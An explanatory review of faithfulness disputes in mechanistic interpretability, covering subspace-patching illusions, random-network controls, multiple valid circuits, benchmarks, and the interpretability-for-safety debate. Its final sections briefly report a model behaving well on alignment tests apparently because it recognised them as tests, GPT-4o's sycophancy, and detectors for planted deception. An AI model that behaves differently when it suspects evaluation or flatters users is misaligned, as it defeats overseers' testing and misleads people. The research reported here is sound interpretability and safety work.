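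The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. Without rescaling, the faithful direction does worse than the illusory one, and with rescaling both pass. The network has a single output, which responds only to changes along (0,2,1), so the effective parts of both directions point the same way, and no version of this test can distinguish the two directions here.

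Makelov and colleagues themselves called the distinction in the toy model artificial. When the axes are rotated, the illusory direction carries the input, and the other two new axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two equally good ways. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, and that components are meaningful units because attention heads and other parts do different jobs. Their case therefore depends on real models.

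### The name task in GPT-2 Small

In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) stop the name movers in layers 9 to 11 from attending to the repeated name. Their signal is mostly about position, meaning whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. An MLP processes the information at each token separately. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this one.

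An illusion could arise in many ways in the MLP, which computes 3,072 hidden activations that a matrix then reduces to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore don't affect the later network.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name position in these hidden activations, and another in the residual stream, the running list of 768 numbers to which every layer adds its output. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. Each test patch went between two sentences that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store". A successful patch should make the model favour the wrong name. They measured

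$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}.$$

A value of 0% means the patch has no effect, 100% means it removes the model's preference for the right name, and anything higher means it reverses that preference. The table also shows, in brackets, how often the model's prediction flipped to the wrong name.

| Location | Learned direction | Its effective part | Everything at that location |
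|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of layer 8 | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) | −8% (0.0%) |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, even though that part by construction cannot influence anything on its own. Patching the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. The effective part had unit length in this experiment, so the objection from the toy network does not apply. Its effect is small because the activation along it hardly differs between the two kinds of sentence.

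In the residual stream all three numbers are similar. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction there as effective if the three main name movers could read it, since every direction is read by some later component. The learned direction was also close to one they had computed independently from the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values to the learned direction for the two name orders. Makelov and colleagues concluded that DAS can find a faithful direction as well as an illusory one, and recommended using it in the residual stream, with checks beyond the final output.

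As a control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of matching scale, trained DAS on the random layer's activations, and added the change its patch produced to the real MLP's output. This worked even better than patching the direction in the real MLP. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the patch's success cannot show that the real layer has. Success seems to depend mainly on where the layer is in the network. They argue that nearly every MLP between two components that exchange a signal should contain such a direction. The signal reaches the MLP, so some direction in its activations will track it, and the output matrix is flexible enough that some other direction will reproduce it.

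### Facts and fact editing

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. For each of 40 pairs of facts, DAS learned a direction in an MLP layer that was meant to make the model replace one fact with the other. For example, replacing the activation along this direction in "The Eiffel Tower is in" with its value from "The Colosseum is in" was meant to make the model answer "Rome". The learned directions often succeeded, but replacing only the part of the activation that could affect the layer's output, or replacing the whole layer's activations, had almost no such effect.

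This result bears on ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, which adds a multiple of the vector $a$ to the layer's output. A patch along a direction $v$ adds a multiple of $Wv$. Makelov and colleagues proved that for any such patch, some edit of ROME's form has the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. Conversely, they could closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on one direction, but the imitation stopped working once they removed that direction's disconnected part.

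This could explain an earlier finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that do not seem to store it. Someone who only wants to change the model may not care which pathway the edit uses, but a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### Did the method find anything?

Wu and colleagues replied that DAS had failed in the MLP. They judge an alignment by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which was only 4.2% there, while GPT-2 Small gets about 91% of the sentences right. In their study of Alpaca, a larger language model, IIA was about 85% even on inputs unlike the training data. When they repeated the IOI experiment, they got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and found that the position signal enters mainly through the attention heads of layer 8. Both groups therefore agree that the MLP contains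 little or no usable information about name position, but they disagree about whether DAS gave a false positive.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Four heads write the signal and three chiefly read it, so no single component should be expected to flip the answer, but three components with an effect of this size would together flip it. They also tried a subspace of 100 directions in the MLP, which raised the effect to 62% and the IIA to 13%. When they separated the disconnected parts from the effective ones, these fell to 17% and 2%. A researcher who demands a high IIA would not have been fooled, but one who looks for components with partial effects, as people who study circuits usually do, could have been.

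Wu and colleagues also objected to the logit measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure falls by about 50%, although the model's behaviour has not changed. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 Small starts with a much stronger preference for the right name. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1. Cutting that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, so the model would still choose the right name, but with much less confidence.

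Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so DAS only had to find some way of producing one particular word. Such a direction matches an algorithm that returns the source's answer, which explains nothing, and would probably fail on other facts. The IOI directions avoid this problem because their test sentences used a new template and new words. In the conference version of the criticism, Geiger and his co-authors say that the effect appears to be strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The objection applies less to the link with fact editing, since a ROME edit also targets a single fact.

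A more general objection underlies these. Activations vary with the input in many directions that later weights ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a faithful direction should exclude them. They would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". On this view, the MLP might contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out and that researchers have found attention heads that partly oppose each other. But they think it implausible that strong signals cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. The random-weights control strongly supports their view, and Wu and colleagues' reply does not discuss it.

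### Pathways that normal inputs never open

Later work examined how often patches succeed by pushing a network into states it would not normally reach. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless departures from the normal range, which have no effect on later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. They also warn that an intervention may do nothing in the contexts a researcher tests and still change behaviour in others.

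Nobody knows which pathway a real model used, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when a pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range, it supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes. These patches did flip the answer, which weakens the suggestion that a high IIA is enough protection. On this task, measuring a patched activation's distance from its nearest normal neighbours identified the false successes less accurately than guessing.

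It did help to force later neurons back into the range they show in normal runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect remained. This check flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successes on a grammar task when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the subspace that seemed to hold the real signal. DAS will evidently use a shortcut if one is available, but these results suggest that shortcuts of this kind are rare in ordinary use. The true figures could be higher, because the check often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

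### Why a part can do more than the whole

In the IOI results, the learned directions had larger effects than everything at the same location, in the residual stream as well as in the MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Write $\Delta$ for the source activation minus the base activation, and $w$ for the gradient of the output, which says how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number. To first order, meaning as long as the network responds roughly in proportion to the change, a patch along a unit direction $d$ changes the output by

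$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching everything. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

The toy network shows this exactly, because it is linear. $\Delta$ is (4,0,4), $w$ is (0,2,1), and patching everything raises the output by 4. The illusory direction contributes 4, the direction (−1,1,0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third unit contributes 4. But a direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ contributes about 8.3, which raises the output from 1 to 9.3, even though the source input gives only 5. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour that direction.

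The usual objective for DAS, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on 90 tasks in fourteen models. At the last activation before the logits, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the result was typically within about 3% of that effect. Inside six smaller models, DAS exceeded the effect of whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, and most of the excess again disappeared when DAS was trained to match the effect of patching the whole activation at each location.

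This finding affects how to interpret the results of CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks by Aryaman Arora (a co-author of the reply) and colleagues. CausalGym ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output. DAS ranks first, and its typical score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had swapped two token positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they fixed the error and retrained DAS, it still beat whole-activation patching on all 19. They attribute this lead to DAS's objective and say the lead does not show that DAS locates linguistic variables more precisely.

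This supports the warning that a successful patch does not prove that the network uses the patched direction, and extends it to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had thought patching was safer. The experiments in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follow their advice to patch there. The paper's method also looks for subspaces that are statistically independent of each other, instead of training them to maximise the effect of a patch, and this second safeguard may matter more.

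Wu and colleagues are right, however, that a direction isn't necessarily illusory when patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful also has a larger effect, 140.7% against 123.6%, while the illusory direction in the toy network only matches the whole activation. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces, but it cannot identify the right direction. The focus on IIA also has some support. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, and most of these DAS effects were probably too small to flip an answer. But at more than half of the locations where DAS had a larger effect than the whole activation, its accuracy was also significantly higher, so IIA can be inflated too.

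The arithmetic isn't evidence for two cancelling signals either. Whenever one part's effect is larger than the total, the rest must have an opposing effect, whether or not the network contains two opposing mechanisms. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat it as a matter of interpretation whether an effect the network doesn't produce on its own is an illusion or latent structure. Nobody yet knows whether any ordinary input can activate the same pathways without a patch, but experiments could settle that part of the question.

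## Wider doubts about faithfulness, and how each community has responded

The dispute over distributed alignment search (DAS) concerns one family of methods, but three other doubts apply to almost any explanation of a network's internals. A method may explain an untrained network as well as a trained one, several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests, and researchers may make causal claims without stating their assumptions. NLP researchers had encountered early forms of the first two by 2019, before Olah's group turned to language models.

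### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that probes could predict linguistic properties surprisingly well from networks with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and a probe that recognises the word can often guess its part of speech. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task as a check. They gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. No network could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang subtracted a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. In ELMo, a language model of the time, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes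 on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

Naming a neuron after the sentences that activate it most can mislead in a similar way. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons in the language model BERT whose top sentences shared an obvious theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. A researcher who looked at only one collection would have confidently misinterpreted what these neurons respond to.

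*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. To apply the test, a researcher scores an explanation of the trained network, then randomises the weights $B$ times and repeats the whole analysis each time. If $k$ of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

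$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.01.

Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised networks. Randomised networks can do well on this task because the average of a review's random word patterns still reflects which words it contains. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. A third experiment probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, and kept the trained word embeddings (the numbers the model first assigns to each token) while randomising the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did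 better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear at the end of the network.

A failed test means that the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything the layers learned. A layer may still contain the information, because much of it may come from the embeddings and survive any later processing.

The experiments cover only probes. Thomas Heap and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders and found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. This shows that a feature's interpretability is weak evidence that the network learned it. It does not show that trained and random networks contain the same features, because a feature that responds to a single word would look interpretable in any network. Causal methods have the same problem, since Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores on untrained models.

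Some researchers regard these as faults of particular methods that better methods will fix. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that many of the fixes so far are statistical checks, which researchers have introduced separately for each method. The checks also take little compute, since randomising a network requires no training. But passing them suggests only that training produced what the method found, and leaves open whether the network uses it.

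### Several explanations for one behaviour

The 2019 dispute over attention was partly about whether an explanation has to be unique. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction, and concluded that the weights did not explain the prediction. Wiegreffe, later a co-author of *Mechanistic?*, and Yuval Pinter replied that attention could be an explanation without being the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, which did not show that a trained model could produce those weights. They proposed other tests, such as whether a model does just as well when it gives every word equal weight. On some tasks it did, so the learned weights could explain little about its predictions there.

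Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the tests used for circuits and causal abstraction. (Méloux also led the 2026 benchmark of causal abstraction measures.) They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for an exhaustive search, which they did in two ways:

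- **Circuit first.** They ran every part of the network on its own, kept the parts that computed XOR perfectly, and listed every consistent way to read the neurons as logic gates.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the gates with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

The first search found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations. The second found 159 alignments, with perfect ones for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A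 larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

Not all of these explanations are real rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example that is easy to check by hand. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both pass the usual test. A preference for small circuits can't decide between them. Forcing a unit to 1 when the input is 0 does:

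| | Ordinary inputs | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | Same as input | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction, A only | Same as input | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction, B only | Same as input | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction, A and B | Same as input | 1 | 1 |

Each small circuit is only part of the explanation, because either pathway is enough on its own. Some of the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted may also be partial, since the researchers treat one algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations. But they also found perfect alignments for different algorithms, and those alignments had already passed the kind of interchange intervention that settles this example. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which further interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

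Defenders of multiple abstractions think this is how computation works. Geiger, Harding and Icard already accept that one network can implement many algorithms. In some cases that is plainly harmless, since a coarse description and a detailed one can both be true. Méloux and colleagues ruled out such cases by fixing the behaviour and the kind of simplification, but they do not insist on a single explanation either. They point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* holds that networks contain explanations researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. Even if both claims are right, two explanations could fit a model equally well.

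Rival explanations sometimes turn out to be parts of a larger one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Chughtai and colleagues explained what small networks learn when trained on group operations, which generalise arithmetic. Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different algorithm. Later work found both explanations incomplete and fitted them into a broader one.

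Whether non-uniqueness is a defect therefore depends on how the explanation will be used. If all the surviving candidates predict the same result, choosing the wrong one does no harm. But in the two-unit network, someone who believes the A-only explanation and deletes A to stop the behaviour will find that it continues.

### Causal claims without stated assumptions

A patching experiment shows that replacing an activation changed the output. To conclude that the network normally works through that activation, researchers must make further assumptions, for instance that the patch did not open a pathway the network leaves unused. Makelov and colleagues' subspace illusion is a case where that assumption fails. Economists who claim a causal effect usually have to state such assumptions, which they call identification assumptions, so that others can challenge them.

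Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should do the same. In May 2026 they published an audit of ten well-known papers. They recorded what kind of causal claim each abstract made and whether the main text stated its assumptions. They also checked whether each paper tested something that could have refuted the claim, and whether it offered a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without saying what would make that score sufficient.

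None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. None contained what Lin and Liu counted as a test that could refute its claim, though three included sensitivity analyses. Five relied on a score in place of stated assumptions, three did so in part, and two kept scores and assumptions separate. The last two, Makelov and colleagues' criticism of subspace patching and Canby and colleagues' study of causal probing, both looked for failures in existing methods.

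Lin and Liu sorted the papers by method, but one can also sort them by community. Six come mainly from the mechanistic community, including the indirect object identification (IOI) paper and two Anthropic papers on sparse autoencoders. Five of these six relied fully on a score. The other four come from academic groups. The three by developers of DAS relied partly on a score, and the fourth, by Canby and colleagues, did not rely on one. The academic papers did slightly better, but with so few papers the difference could easily be an accident of selection.

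The audit has other weaknesses. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Some of the judgements are debatable. For example, the audit records no test that could have refuted Wang and colleagues' claim about their IOI circuit, although they tested whether the circuit was complete and reported gaps. The audit also lists GPT-2 as the model in one of the Anthropic studies, which actually used a one-layer transformer that Anthropic had trained. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers again found no section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were very unlikely to find one. They agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time, not far above chance. The argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, but the audit can't show how common the omission is or which community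 is worse.

### A common set of tests

The clearest joint response has been to test methods on the same tasks. Aaron Mueller and colleagues, including Geiger and Wiegreffe, released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025, and that year's BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition. The tasks include IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and the four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The organisers scored entries on test data hidden from competitors.

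In the first track, competitors had to find circuits. The benchmark replaces every component outside a circuit $C$ with its value from another input, and measures $m$, how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. With $N$ for the whole network and $\emptyset$ for an empty circuit, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full network does. The benchmark computes $f$ for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and derives two scores from the curve of $f$ against circuit size. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that perform well, even if they outperform the network. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that match the network more closely. Only the second score suits someone who wants to know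 what the network does, including what it does badly.

Three teams entered eight methods. One measure was how closely a circuit matched the network, with 0 being perfect and random circuits scoring about 0.7. The strongest entry on this measure discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, against 0.03 for the best existing methods, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of a simple baseline. An entry that averaged the results of several methods did best on performance, scoring 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 Small against 2.30 for the best baseline. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure. Two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov, were also on the team that entered the connection-filtering method.

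The second track asked for the part of an activation that stands for a given variable. One team entered, with two non-linear extensions of DAS. The table gives the IIA in Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers:

| Variable | DAS | Simpler extension | More flexible extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| A city's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| A city's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
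| "Carry the one" in addition | 54 | 53 | not entered |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 | not entered | 81 |

The gains on facts about cities are large, but Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods may find variables the model does not contain, and ask for more controls. The scores alone can't show whether this happened here. A benchmark lets researchers compare methods, but a better score means a more faithful explanation only if the measure is sound.

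*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also brought the communities together. Sharkey and colleagues treat checking an explanation as a separate stage, which comes after dividing a network into parts and describing what each part does.

### What faithfulness is needed for

Potts, one of the developers of activation patching and DAS, doubted in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that interpretability had yet made AI safer. He gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody needed to analyse the model's circuits to find or fix the problem. Potts was still optimistic about the long run, because he thought behavioural tests would eventually fail as the stakes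 rose. But he advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety", do more theory and work on improving models.

In December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team thanked Potts and others who had made its points earlier, but its advice was nearly the opposite of his. Potts wanted to keep the ambition to understand models and loosen the tie to safety, whereas the team kept safety as its goal and gave up on complete reverse engineering. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and had learned little about whether they were useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

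The post's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did not need a circuit to interpret this result, but they had to assume that subtracting the vector changed the model's behaviour by reducing its awareness of being tested. If the vector also carried something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour directly. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility in a footnote and considers it unlikely. Even a pragmatic result can therefore depend on a faithful explanation, though only of one direction and one effect.

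Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that methods that work for unknown reasons may fail without warning on future models, and that the field can measure its progress towards full understanding. He says every existing method still scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness, so researchers should work towards those tests through weaker ones. His team's recent circuits use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the IOI circuit has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. But his team trained new models with few connections to get such small circuits, and has not yet shown that the method can explain existing models. One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for approximate answers is already doing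 pragmatic interpretability.

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that safety researchers might leave the field. By the end of 2025, this had only partly happened. The DeepMind team still studied model internals where that helped, but said its new programme was no longer really mechanistic interpretability. Gao and other safety researchers continued the original project, while Potts, an academic, recommended putting some distance between interpretability and safety.

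In 2026 Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, treated the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six legitimate directions. They report no agreement on whether safety will always require understanding mechanisms, but think such understanding will remain indispensable in the near term for finding failures that behavioural tests miss. Some of that work can be done with little explanation of how the model works. Researchers have caught deliberately planted deceptive behaviour by reading a model's activations, and such a detector only has to be reliable on the inputs it will be used on. Establishing that a model is free of deception is much harder, because a backup pathway or a second mechanism would make the claim false. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report, for example, that they found no deception circuit among the top-scoring tenth of components, rather than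 that none exists.
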